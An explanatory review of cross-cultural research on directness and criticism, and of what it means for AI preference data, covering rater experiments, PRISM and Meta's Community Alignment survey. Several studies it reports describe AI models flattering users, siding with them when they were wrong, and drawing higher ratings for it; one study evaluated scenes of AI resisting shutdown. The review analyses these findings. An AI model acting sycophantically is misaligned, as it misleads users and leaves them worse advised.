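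In their final experiment, Sanchez-Burks and colleagues varied the language of the questionnaire instead of the participants' nationality. They randomly distributed Thai and English versions to employees of two American companies in Thailand, all of whom had said they were equally fluent in both languages. Among the 151 who replied, those who answered in English described themselves as less indirect at work than outside it, while those who answered in Thai reported no difference, as in the earlier experiments. However, 83 per cent of the Thai questionnaires came back but only 54 per cent of the English ones, so the two groups may have differed in ways other than language. If the effect is real and extends to ratings, the same Thai rater could prefer franker criticism when working in English.

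Other studies examine how people react to being criticised. *Patterns of interpersonal criticism in Japan and United States* (Nomura and Barnlund, 1983) is the study that later writers cite most often on this subject, generally for the finding that Americans defend themselves actively against criticism while Japanese people respond passively. Some writers draw much broader conclusions from it. A 2018 article on the illegal demolition of housing in China lists it among the evidence that members of collectivist societies deal with conflict passively, but a comparison of Japan and the United States is weak support for such a general claim.

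Someone who says little in reply to criticism may still welcome it and make good use of it. In experiments published in 2001, Steven Heine and colleagues told participants that they had done well or badly on a task and then measured how long they persisted with a similar one. Japanese participants persisted longer after failure than after success, while North Americans did the opposite.

### Willingness to criticise a friend

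In a University of Chicago master's thesis, *Cross-cultural differences in giving critical feedback*, Zhu (2023) tested the common expectation that Chinese people avoid criticism more than Americans do. Zhu describes two accounts that make opposite predictions. According to the older one, Chinese people value harmony and want to protect everyone's face, so they should withhold criticism or express it indirectly. According to the newer one, which the psychologist Thomas Talhelm proposed and calls responsibilism, people in much of China, especially the regions with a history of rice farming, feel strong duties towards those close to them and will tell them unpleasant truths for their own good. Zhu adds that social norms are stricter in China, which should give people more reason to correct a friend who falls short.

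The thesis surveyed 200 Americans and 184 Chinese people, each in their own language. Participants thought of a friend who lacked some skill, described a shortcoming they had never mentioned to that friend, and predicted what would happen if they did. They then rated their willingness to speak up from 1 to 8. The Chinese participants averaged 4.65 and the Americans 4.28, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

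That gap is about a fifth of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen Chinese participant would be more willing to criticise than a randomly chosen American only about 55 per cent of the time. The samples also came from different survey companies, and 75 per cent of the Chinese participants were women, compared with 42 per cent of the Americans. Zhu's conclusion that Chinese people are more willing to criticise is stronger than these figures warrant, but the figures are evidence against the idea that Chinese people are much less willing.

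The two groups differed more clearly in the consequences they expected:

| Expected consequence, from 1 to 7 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The criticism would help the friend improve | 3.78 | 4.44 |
| It would hurt the friend's feelings | 4.69 | 4.35 |
| It would make the critic look bad | 4.45 | 4.18 |
| It would damage the friendship | 3.93 | 3.92 |

The last row fits poorly with the harmony account, which predicts that Chinese people worry more about damaging relationships. In Zhu's statistical model, Chinese participants' higher expectations of usefulness accounted for about 0.31 points of the difference in willingness. The thesis also reports a total effect of country of only 0.03 points, which is inconsistent with the 0.37-point gap between the averages. The 0.03 figure is probably mislabelled and is actually the difference that remained after the model accounted for the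 expected consequences.

Zhu's survey leaves responsibilism largely untested. Responsibilism implies that people are frank with those they feel responsible for and more reserved with everyone else, but every participant was thinking of a friend. The survey also did not cover how people word their criticism. Someone willing to raise a friend's shortcoming may do so very indirectly, so Zhu's results are compatible with greater indirectness in China.

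### How people judge fixed wording

Some experiments give people in different countries the same wording to judge. In *Indirectness and Politeness in Requests* (1987), Blum-Kulka reported how speakers of Hebrew and English rated several ways of making a request. Participants read a description of a situation and judged the requests relative to one another, for directness and for politeness. Some requests were direct orders, some used a conventional indirect form, such as "Can you open the window?", and some were hints, such as remarking that the room is stuffy.

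Hebrew and English speakers both considered the conventional indirect forms the most polite, ahead of hints, which were much more indirect. On the directness scale, where higher scores mean less direct, hints scored 7.1 in Hebrew and 6.4 in English, while the conventional forms scored 3.0 and 2.7. Blum-Kulka argued that a polite request seems to leave the hearer a choice but takes little effort to understand. "Can you open the window?" does both because everyone knows the formula, whereas a hint leaves the hearer to work out what the speaker wants.

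Americans considered hints more polite than Israelis did. Blum-Kulka connected this with *dugri*, the Hebrew word for straight talk, which Israelis associate with sincerity and solidarity. Honest disapproval should also threaten face less where people value sincerity. An alternative explanation is that clarity is part of politeness everywhere, because a vague remark imposes mental work on the listener. Blum-Kulka left it to later research to decide between the two explanations. Results for Korean, published in 2011 within the same framework, showed an even weaker link between indirectness and politeness. Hints and some conventional indirect forms had no significant correlation with politeness in Korean, and speakers considered some direct forms, such as saying what one wants, polite. These results are hard to reconcile with the assumption that speakers in a high-context culture always consider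 indirectness polite.

If Blum-Kulka's findings about requests also hold for criticism, raters may like a familiar softening formula and dislike a hint that makes them search for the fault. "You may want to reconsider this" is a stock phrase in English-speaking offices, so people who have worked in one may understand at once that the price is wrong. A rater who learned English elsewhere may have to guess what the phrase means. However, Blum-Kulka's participants did not judge criticism, and missing a request harms the hearer less than missing a warning harms a user.

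The experiment closest to a rater's task, also by Sanchez-Burks and colleagues, did use criticism. In earlier American research, participants had received a partner's very poor evaluation, which averaged 3.14 on a scale from 1 to 9, and had written the partner a note about it. The researchers chose one of the most indirect notes, which named three strengths and then said of the other areas that "some are poor, but frankly it's difficult to evaluate those areas. Good job!" Bilinguals translated the note into Chinese and Korean, and others translated it back as a check. Business students (55 Americans, 59 Chinese and 47 Koreans) read it in their own language and tried to reconstruct the original scores. Half were told that it came from an employee's performance review, and half that one friend was describing another's results on a personality test.

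| Readers | Average guess, performance review | Average guess, personality test |
|---|---|---|
| Americans | 6.24 | 5.86 |
| Chinese | 6.44 | 6.38 |
| Koreans | 6.00 | 6.26 |

The researchers found no reliable difference between the countries in either setting, although they had expected the Chinese and Korean readers to see through the politeness more easily, at least in the performance review. Americans guessed significantly higher in the performance review than in the other setting, as the theory of American office manners predicts, but the effect of the setting did not differ reliably between the groups.

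Readers in all three countries overestimated the scores by about three points, while the largest difference between countries was about half a point. Because the midpoint of the scale meant average performance, they took a very poor evaluation for a fairly good one. Nearly everyone seems to miss criticism worded this softly. However, the experiment used only one note, written by an American, and phrases such as "frankly" and "Good job!" may have struck Chinese and Korean readers differently. Each average also generally came from fewer than 30 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest cultural difference. Participants didn't say whether they liked the note.

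Two other comparisons did find differences. In work from the early 1980s, summarised by Berrios and colleagues, the linguist Deborah Tannen asked people to interpret written scenarios and found that Americans chose more direct interpretations than Greeks or Greek Americans. The Greek Americans' answers suggest that families can keep their conversational habits after moving to another country. In 1993, Rinnert and a colleague asked readers to evaluate essays on the disadvantages of television, some organised in an American style and others in a Japanese style. Japanese students with little experience of English writing tended to prefer the Japanese style and criticised the American-style essay as repetitive and one-sided. Native English-speaking teachers tended to prefer the American style and criticised the Japanese-style essay for lacking a position.

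Experienced Japanese students and Japanese teachers of English fell in between. This is probably the most relevant finding for recruiting raters, because people who can judge English responses have often studied or worked in English for years. Their votes may differ from those of other people from their country, and a dataset that records only their nationality would understate the cultural difference.

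### Who took part, and when

Most of these data came from students, and much of the work on criticism used business students. Business students are convenient to compare because their education is fairly similar in places as far apart as Nanjing and the American Midwest, but that similarity may hide differences in the wider population. Japanese students may represent Japanese adults especially poorly, because many people in Japan learn the stricter manners of company life only after they are hired. Some samples were unbalanced in other ways. For example, 44 of the 47 Koreans who read the indirect performance note were men.

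Williamson (2025), in *Current theories and epistemologies of couple communication center White American modes*, points out that White Americans make up the vast majority of samples in studies of how couples communicate. Advice on criticism from this research, such as stating complaints openly, may therefore reflect one group's norms more than what works for couples in general.

Many of the comparisons are also old. The Korean participants in the 2003 experiment on performance notes had an average age of 35, so they would now be in their late fifties. Younger Koreans have grown up with online reviews and comment threads, and it is unclear how well the earlier results describe them.

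Chen and Wang, whom Berrios and colleagues cite, complained in 2021 that researchers constantly compare East Asia with the West and pay too little attention to how indirectness varies within East Asia. Talhelm's distinction between rice-growing and other regions implies that a sample from Shanghai could differ from one from Beijing, yet most datasets would label both as Chinese.

Rank also has a large influence, which may vary across cultures. In *Comparative Analysis of Interpersonal Communication of Japanese and American Business People*, Kobayashi used questionnaires about apologies, refusals and compliments in the office. The Japanese respondents tended to change their wording to suit the other person's position and age. The Americans preferred not to, though they did adjust the wording of compliments to their own status. The study didn't cover criticism, but it suggests why there is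 unlikely to be a single "Japanese level of directness". A Japanese manager and a new recruit may word the same objection very differently, so if an experiment didn't specify their ranks, participants would have to imagine them.

### From human critics to chatbots

Zhu's participants were less willing to speak up when they expected criticism to damage the friendship, a worry that doesn't arise when the critic is a chatbot. Chinese and American participants expected about equal damage, so removing this worry might make raters from both countries more tolerant of frank criticism by a similar amount. The expected benefit to the person criticised still matters when the critic is a chatbot. If Chinese raters believe more strongly than Americans that criticism helps people improve, they might vote for Response A more often, contrary to the stereotype. Zhu did not test this, and people may doubt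 that anyone changes their behaviour on a chatbot's advice.

Hall's scheme is hard to apply to text chat, which removes the pauses, glances and shared history that high-context communication depends on. People used to such cues might read more into the few words they have, or they might just as easily decide that a machine means exactly what it writes. The scheme is consistent with either outcome, as are the theories of politeness.

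Results about how people interpret criticism probably carry over to AI preference data better than results about their willingness to voice it. Someone who reconstructs an evaluation from an indirect note does much the same task as a rater who works out how serious a fault a chatbot's wording implies, and both are reading criticism of someone else. However, a reader may trust "Good job!" from a program either less or more than the same words from a colleague.

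Raters who choose a gentler reply for a stranger's sake may also misjudge what the stranger wants. Zhu cites American research by Abi-Esber and colleagues (2022), who found that people underestimate how much others want constructive criticism. It is unknown whether this mistake is larger in some countries than in others.

The effects of the task's setting and language are easier to test. Self-reports collected by Sanchez-Burks and colleagues suggest that American and East Asian raters should disagree more about criticism of a business plan than of a wedding speech, and that bilingual raters should favour frankness when judging work-related responses in English. A developer could test both predictions by giving the same bilingual raters matched pairs of responses to a business plan and a wedding speech, and randomly assigning the language.

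## Experiments in which people from several countries judge AI responses

Researchers can show many people the same critical chatbot response, or versions that differ in one respect, and ask what they think of it. Most have done this only with Americans. Those experiments show how Americans react when an AI contradicts them and how much their reactions vary. A difference between countries has to be distinguishable from this variation within a country.

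### How Americans rate an assistant that disagrees

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, adds a third experiment to the two in its preprint. All 2,405 participants were based in the United States and fluent in English. In two experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had sided with the poster. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed the poster's behaviour or agreed with the forum users. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight exchanges.

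Participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher than that of the others, a gap of roughly half a point to one point on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and said they would be more likely to return to it. But the sycophantic replies left them more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise, so the replies they rated more highly were probably worse advice.

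To separate the effect of the verdict from that of tone, researchers in one experiment prepared each reply in two styles, one neutral and machine-like and the other warm and casual, like a message from a close friend. The warm style made no significant difference to the quality ratings, so participants seem to have marked down the verdict itself. However, the warm replies still said clearly that the person was in the wrong, so the experiment does not show how participants would have rated a hedged verdict.

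Another experiment attributed the same replies to either a person or an AI. Participants rated quality about 0.6 points higher when they believed a person had written the reply, so research on human critics may not apply to chatbots.

None of the three experiments had a neutral option. The researchers explain that readers often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. According to the earlier preprint, the non-sycophantic chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the gap in ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of condemnation more than a liking for praise.

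*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* included a neutral assistant in the experiment in which 500 American adults chose a conversation partner. Each participant described a personal situation and had three exchanges about it with each assistant. The assistants were unlabelled, came in random order and had the same instructions on tone and format. The challenging assistant pointed out flaws and contradictions in the user's reasoning. A second run of the model edited the neutral assistant's replies to remove any leftover validation.

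As the opening section reported, 54.6 per cent of participants chose the sycophantic assistant. The published test statistic implies that about 25 per cent chose one of the other two and about 20 per cent chose the other. It is unclear which was more popular, but at least a fifth of participants preferred the assistant that challenged them. Whichever assistant people chose, they were about equally likely to say that it had given the most useful advice.

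*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) measured both a model's accuracy and people's opinion of it. Naveed and Fain used different instructions to create four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, another OpenAI model. An "objective" version put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, two were mildly and strongly sycophantic, and an ordinary version behaved as the model usually does. In a test with a simulated user who kept insisting on a wrong answer, the objective version ended up correct on 81.9 per cent of questions, the ordinary version on 59.6 per cent and the strongly sycophantic version on 8.7 per cent.

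In the first of two experiments with people, 200 participants in the United States each discussed three policy proposals, such as a standard four-day working week, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, the objective version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. Participants apparently penalised independent judgement. Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the ordinary one on any of these measures, perhaps because the ordinary version was already quite sycophantic.

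The instructions changed both how often the assistant disagreed and how it expressed disagreement, so Naveed and Fain cannot say which of these changes people disliked. The *Science* experiment on tone suggests it was the disagreement itself, although its participants read about personal disputes rather than debating policy.

In the second experiment, 198 participants drafted two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and asked an assistant for comments at least twice before revising. Those who used the objective version of the assistant added an average of about 15 words to a draft, compared with about 7 for those who used the mildly sycophantic version. An AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. The emails were simple, so frank criticism may not have been able to improve them much.

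The Americans in these experiments disagreed a good deal with one another. If 54.6 per cent of all Americans would choose the sycophantic assistant, two random groups of 25 Americans would typically differ by about 11 percentage points by chance. Cross-cultural experiments often have groups of about that size.

### English, German and Chinese speakers

*Pushback in a Haystack* recruited 300 native speakers of English, German and Chinese through Prolific, a website for finding paid participants. The English speakers lived in the United States, while the others could live anywhere. Chinese speakers had to copy out by hand a line by the Tang dynasty poet Li Bai, which helped to exclude bots.

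Participants played a student preparing for an exam who had asked a model for search terms about a statement. They did not know the statement was false. They rated its accuracy from 1 to 5, read the model's response, listed the three best search terms in it and then rated the statement again. Each person did this for five statements from subjects such as astronomy and statistics. Each statement was one that at least one model had failed to reject when asked directly, so the errors were not obvious.

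The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of response, all chosen from real model outputs:

| Kind of response | What it contained | English and German speakers | Chinese speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit refutation | Several phrases saying outright that the statement was wrong, sometimes with hedged disagreement as well | Reliable correction | No reliable correction |
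| Indirect pushback | At most two lines of hedged disagreement | No reliable correction | No reliable correction |
| Affirmation, then indirect pushback | At least two phrases of praise or confirmation, followed by hedged disagreement | No reliable correction | Reliable correction |
| Affirmation only | At least two phrases of praise or confirmation | No reliable correction | No reliable correction |

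Even after reading the kinds of response that helped, participants often did not call the false statement inaccurate. English speakers called it inaccurate in 46.7 per cent of their ratings after an explicit refutation, and German speakers in 43.8 per cent. After indirect pushback, the figure was just under 29 per cent for both groups. The responses were long and technical. In the larger collection from which the researchers drew them, responses to this kind of request averaged about 47 lines, of which only two or three contained pushback. Participants looking for search terms could easily overlook those lines.

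Repetition may partly explain the advantage of explicit refutation. The explicit responses contained several phrases of refutation, while the purely indirect ones had at most two lines of disagreement. Readers were therefore less likely to miss the correction in the explicit responses, regardless of how direct the wording was. The researchers considered having a model write matched versions, but found it hard to control the wording precisely while keeping the responses natural.

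Hall's idea of high-context communication does not explain the Chinese result well. It implies that Chinese readers are used to finding criticism in indirect wording, so indirect pushback should also have worked without the preceding praise. It also doesn't explain why explicit refutation failed, since Chinese readers presumably understand the phrase "is incorrect".

The particular texts may explain this result. The researchers could not use the same statements in all three languages, because too few had responses of all four kinds in each. A German speaker might judge a statement about chemistry and a Chinese speaker one about history. With five statements per language, a single confusing response made up a fifth of the responses people in that condition read. Within each language, the researchers used the same statements across the four conditions, so comparisons between kinds of response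 are more trustworthy than comparisons between languages.

The Chinese speakers' higher education might also explain the pattern. Someone with a graduate degree may recognise "is highly controversial" as an academic way of rejecting a claim, or may rely on their own knowledge and ignore the model. Education alone would not obviously explain the pattern, since German speakers were also more educated than English speakers, but the two groups responded similarly. The researchers tried to balance the groups, but Prolific had too few Chinese participants.

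The groups were also small, with 100 people divided among four conditions, or about 25 in each. The researchers report that changes in belief varied widely within every condition. An effect may be similar in two groups even if it is significant in only one, so the cultural difference would need a direct test. All participants read the instructions in English, so the German and Chinese speakers could work in English, as many raters can, and may differ from compatriots who cannot.

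Participants also said how clear and helpful they found each response, which is closer to what a rater does, but the comparison of the four kinds of response is about what participants believed. A response can correct readers' beliefs and still annoy them. Naveed and Fain's participants gave their lowest ratings to the version that was most accurate under pressure, so the English speakers whom explicit refutation corrected best might well prefer other responses.

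The results suggest that some votes do not reflect how people like to be criticised. A rater who overlooks two hedged lines in a long response cannot find them tactful or evasive. If the other response simply confirms the false statement, this rater would think that both agreed with the user and might pick the one with the better search terms. If one language group overlooks hedges more often than another, the two groups' votes could differ even if they would judge the criticism the same way once they noticed it.

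### Raters in 12 countries

In the 12-country study by Ayad and colleagues, each of the 60 raters judged the 31 scenes adapted to their own country, for a total of 1,860 verdicts on 372 scenes. The scenes covered 11 questions about six kinds of behaviour, including political bias, stereotyping and resistance to being shut down. Two of the questions dealt with delusional sycophancy.

In the Philippine scene about *usog*, for example, the AI rejects the folk explanation of an illness and names medical causes, but agrees to help the user log a visit and the symptoms for a doctor. Raters could answer that the AI showed the behaviour, showed it partially or did not show it, and each answer came with a prewritten reason. The reason for "partially" was that keeping the log still gave the folk story some legitimacy, and the reason for "no" was that the log was meant for a physician. Claude Sonnet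 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote both the scenes and the reasons, so raters may sometimes have picked the most persuasive argument instead of judging independently.

The most common answer was the same in all 12 countries on only one of the 11 questions, and on four questions some countries gave opposite answers. For example, in scenes that invoked a stereotype, most verdicts from Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were that the AI had stereotyped, while most from the other countries were that it had done so partially or not at all. The paper's counts are not quite consistent. According to the caption of its chart of majority verdicts, eight questions drew all three answers, so "yes" and "no" would both have appeared on at least eight questions, not four. One of the counts may refer to something other than national majorities.

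Opposite majorities can easily arise by chance in groups this small. Suppose that each verdict has a 60 per cent chance of being "yes" in every country, and that each country gives 15 independent verdicts, about as many as in this study. Any one country would then have about a 21 per cent chance of a "no" majority, and the chance of at least one such majority among the 12 countries would be about 94 per cent. In the actual study, the same five people gave all of a country's verdicts, which makes chance differences even more likely.

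Raters from the same country often disagreed. Ayad and colleagues measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The overall figure was 0.28. Agreement was highest in Nigeria (0.54) and Egypt (0.52), and lower in the United States (0.36), Germany (0.20) and France (0.10). With agreement as low as in France, the combined judgement of five raters depends mostly on which five took part.

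The localised scenes also make it hard to compare raters across countries. If the Filipino verdicts are lenient, Filipinos may be lenient judges, or the AI may have behaved better in the Philippine scenes. No two countries judged the same scene, so the data cannot separate these explanations, and recruiting more raters would not help. The researchers could have kept the realistic local scenes and also shown some of them to raters from other countries, although outsiders might not understand all the references.

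Raters in every country tended to judge that the AI was not guilty of delusional sycophancy. The questions were whether practical help counts as endorsing the belief behind it, and whether the overall direction of a conversation matters or only what the AI says in each reply. These scenes are the closest in the study to a critical response, so the agreement may mean that people in many countries accept a response that rejects a belief and then helps the user anyway. But if most of the scenes resembled the one about *usog*, in which the AI disagrees before it helps, raters were tolerating a fairly good response rather than flattery.

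### AI judges in place of raters

Human judgements are expensive to collect, so Ayad and colleagues also tested whether AI models could provide them. Four models judged the same scenes, and the researchers compared each model's answer with that of the majority of local raters. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, matched the majority 67.7 per cent of the time. It scored 0.631 on the agreement scale, almost the same as the more expensive Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0.633.

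The model judges' verdicts varied less from country to country than the human raters' did. Ayad and colleagues conclude that the models default to a single viewpoint and understate real cultural differences. If so, a developer who replaced an international rater pool with such a judge would lose most of the variety the pool was meant to provide.

Part of the flattening may be harmless. When five people decide a country's verdict, some of the variation between countries is due to chance, and a model that matched every chance majority would be a worse judge. The models did best in countries where raters agreed with one another, particularly Nigeria. The researchers accept that where raters disagree, a mismatch with the majority may not be a model error. They could estimate how much real variation the models miss by recruiting a second group of raters in each country and checking how well the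 first group's verdicts predict the second's.

Ayad and colleagues then used Gemini 3 Flash to score simulated conversations with 13 models, on a scale from 1 for no sign of a behaviour to 10 for a strong one. Some scores changed greatly when a conversation was set in a particular country. For political bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.78 when no country was specified but averaged 2.72 across the 12 countries. For delusional sycophancy, no model's average across countries clearly differed from its score with no country specified. This fits the raters' similar leniency, but if Gemini applied one viewpoint to every country, it might also give similar scores to conversations that local people would score differently.

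### Conversational style in ten countries

The largest of these experiments was about an assistant's manner and involved no criticism. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz et al., 2025), 3,500 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for a few minutes about everyday subjects such as food. Participants used their country's survey language, such as Hindi in India, Arabic in Egypt and English in Nigeria.

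In the first study, 1,100 people rated on a five-point scale how humanlike the chatbot seemed. The average was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. People in the first group may have found the chatbot more humanlike, but they may also tend to give higher scores to anything, which a single set of ratings cannot rule out.

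The second study largely avoids this problem by comparing people within each country. It randomly assigned 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States to one of four versions of the chatbot, which combined two designs with two levels of sociability. The design was either plain and consistent or more human, with a name, a human emoji, informal wording and pauses before replies. The sociable versions were warm, showed empathy and asked follow-up questions, while the others kept to facts and the task.

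Across all six countries, participants rated the version with both human features about 0.4 points more humanlike than the plain one and wrote more to it. They did not trust it more, and the two versions received almost identical amounts in a game where participants could entrust points to the chatbot.

Some countries differed from the average. In Brazil, the humanlike versions increased people's desire to use the chatbot again, their tendency to see it as a friend and their self-reported trust in it. In Japan, the version with the human design but without the added warmth lowered all three. Each country had only about 100 people per version, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues present these results as exploratory. They compared three versions with the plain one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. About five of these would look significant by chance at the usual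 threshold.

If the Japanese result is real, developers can't assume that making criticism chatty will make it more acceptable. An informal "Hmm, I'm not sure about that price 😅" might seem friendly in São Paulo but presumptuous in Osaka. The researchers suggest that people in Japan are familiar with humanlike machines and therefore quick to notice when one seems inauthentic. Yoshiko Matsumoto's account of Japanese politeness suggests another possibility, that an informal style is out of place between strangers whatever the message. Testing an informal Japanese version with a machine's name and icon would help to distinguish between these explanations.

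## What preference datasets record about raters from different countries

A few dozen people supplied most of the judgements in the first well-known preference datasets. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and compare responses for InstructGPT, its 2022 forerunner to ChatGPT. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, from the same year, contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 raters, but 28 of those raters made most of them, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Those 28 must have averaged more than 3,000 comparisons each.

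All of HH-RLHF is in English, only one person judged each prompt, and the published data do not identify that person. Researchers therefore cannot use it to compare countries, or even individual raters' tastes. Later datasets record much more about their raters and are far larger than the experiments described so far, although nobody designed them to study criticism.

### Agreement with the user in English data

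In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues studied which qualities of a response predicted raters' choices in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They described each pair of responses by 23 features, including how well a response matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature changes the odds of a response being chosen when the others stay the same. It correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of choices in pairs not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features.

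A response that challenges the user's belief would therefore tend to lose to an equally good one that does not. However, a few raters made most of the choices, so the result may partly reflect their tastes.

Later work found a weaker and less regular pattern. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite Cheng and colleagues, who found that preferred responses in four datasets were only slightly more sycophantic than rejected ones. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' own three datasets, the preferred and rejected responses often validated the user equally, and the largest margins in favour of validation often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. They conclude that the pressure towards agreement depends on the subject, whether the user's claim is valid and how the developer collected the ratings.

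### PRISM and the ranking of models by region

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. The researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific in November and December 2023. Most Prolific workers outside Britain and the United States live in Europe or North America, so they recruited separately in 33 countries to balance the regions. They also matched their British and American samples to census figures, which gave those two countries a large share of the total.

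Participants answered a questionnaire and then held six conversations with AI models. Two could be about anything, two were about the participant's values and two were about something controversial in their community or country. In each conversation, up to four of the study's 21 models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and then continued the conversation with the highest-rated model.

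Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by how often each beat the others, and the ranking changed with the participants' region. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, a small Llama model from Meta fell seven places in Asia, and a small model from the French company Mistral rose seven places in Africa. Some of this movement may be due to chance, because rankings based on 100 randomly chosen people were very noisy. The ranking also changed with the subject of the conversation. Zephyr, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not in unguided conversations, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the opposite. People in different regions raised somewhat different subjects (Americans asked about abortion more often than anyone else), so a model could gain places in a region because of what people there asked.

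The researchers looked for features of the responses that explained the scores. Longer answers, numbered lists and a closing question raised scores. Refusals lowered them more than phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" did. Together these features explained only 6 per cent of the variation in scores (an R squared of 0.06).

The analysis does not show that manner hardly matters to raters, because it did not measure hedging, praise or directness. It also did not adjust for differences in how raters use the scale, which add variation that no feature of a response can explain. Kirk and colleagues recommend that later studies separate style from content and adjust for differences between participants.

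In the questionnaire, participants rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and safety, and after each conversation they rated how much the same qualities had influenced their choice. The two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated. People who say they value frank criticism may likewise not choose it, which is another reason to be cautious about self-reported directness in cross-cultural research.

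Two features of PRISM limit what it can show about criticism. All participants spoke English, so those from Thailand or Korea may have judged responses by the manners they associate with English, as the experiment with Thai employees suggests. The researchers also told every model to answer in 50 words or fewer, so that length would not dominate the ratings. A response that short could hardly acknowledge the work behind the meal-delivery plan, explain the loss on each box and propose a new price. The limit also prevented raters from overlooking a correction buried in a long answer, as readers may have done in *Pushback in a Haystack*.

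PRISM also shows how much people from one country disagree. In the American sample, the most popular model would be a participant's first choice only 45 per cent of the time when shown with three others picked at random. Choosing a model based on the preferences of 100 white Americans instead of a representative 100 seemed to suit the population as a whole slightly better but left non-white participants worse off.

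### A survey of 15,000 people

The Community Alignment project, which researchers at Meta published in 2025 and revised in 2026, began with nationally representative surveys of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person read 20 everyday requests, such as one for help with public speaking, in a language of their country, and chose the best of four responses to each. The researchers had selected three of the responses to express contrasting values. In some sets, one response stressed religion, family and authority (which they call traditional values), another stressed reason and individual choice (secular-rational values), and a third balanced the two. Other sets contrasted economic and physical security (survival values) with personal autonomy and tolerance (self-expression values). The fourth response in each set was the default response from the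 model Llama 3.3.

People within each country differed widely in the values they preferred, but the overall pattern was similar in all five countries. The researchers had reason to expect national differences, because the two contrasts come from the World Values Survey, where they separate countries clearly. The researchers suggest that everyday requests may not bring out the divisions that appear in answers to survey questions about God or abortion. Similarly, raters in two countries could differ in their stated attitudes to frankness and still vote alike on criticism of a cover letter.

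The survey did find one large difference between countries. Americans chose the default response 61 per cent of the time, Italians 53, the French 51, Brazilians 45 and Indians 35. The main analysis excluded these choices because they would have skewed the results towards self-expression values. Americans may have been more used to the default style of chatbots. Or the translations may have suited some languages better, although half of the Indian participants read the responses in English. Careless participants would also pull a country's figure towards 25 per cent, the rate expected from random choice.

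### Why similar responses hide preferences

The researchers also had 21 models answer the same requests. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, and the models' positions covered only 41 per cent of people's preferences. This matters for preference data because developers usually sample the responses that raters compare from one or more models. In an average set of four responses sampled this way, the chance that at least one expressed traditional values was 15 per cent.

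Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would prefer an answer that mentions their faith, and others a secular one. If all four candidate answers are secular, religious raters must choose on other grounds, perhaps length or warmth. Their votes then look much like everyone else's, so the developer doesn't learn that they wanted a religious answer.

The Bradley-Terry formula makes the problem precise. Suppose that a rater's reward for a response is $r = wb + q$, where $b$ is how blunt the response is, $w$ is how much the rater likes bluntness (negative for someone who dislikes it) and $q$ is the value of everything else about the response. A rater's choice between two responses then depends on this difference:

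$$r_A - r_B = w(b_A - b_B) + (q_A - q_B)$$

If the responses are equally blunt, $b_A - b_B$ is zero and $w$ has no effect. Every value of $w$ then fits the votes equally well, however many the developer collects.

Pairs of responses that differ only slightly in bluntness provide little evidence of how raters' preferences differ. For example, one rater might have $w = 0.5$ and another $w = -0.5$, and the two responses might be equal except in bluntness. If response A is four points blunter than B, the first rater chooses A 88 per cent of the time and the second 12 per cent, so a few dozen votes would be enough to show that they disagree. If A is only 0.2 points blunter, the figures are 52.5 and 47.5 per cent, and a researcher would need roughly 1,600 votes from each rater to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

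*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* tested how similar candidate responses affect training. For the opening requests in PRISM, the researchers assembled three sets of candidates. The first came from sampling Llama 3.3 repeatedly, and the second was PRISM's original responses from 21 models. For the third, they told Llama 3.3 to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", a technique they call negatively correlated sampling. GPT-4o then played a rater who always preferred one kind of value. The researchers used four methods to train two Llama models on its choices, and had GPT-4o judge how often the trained model's answers expressed the value better than the original model's. A score of 50 per cent means training changed nothing.

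The table gives results for the smaller Llama model trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

| Value the rater preferred | Repeated samples from one model | Responses from 21 models | Deliberately contrasting responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
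| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

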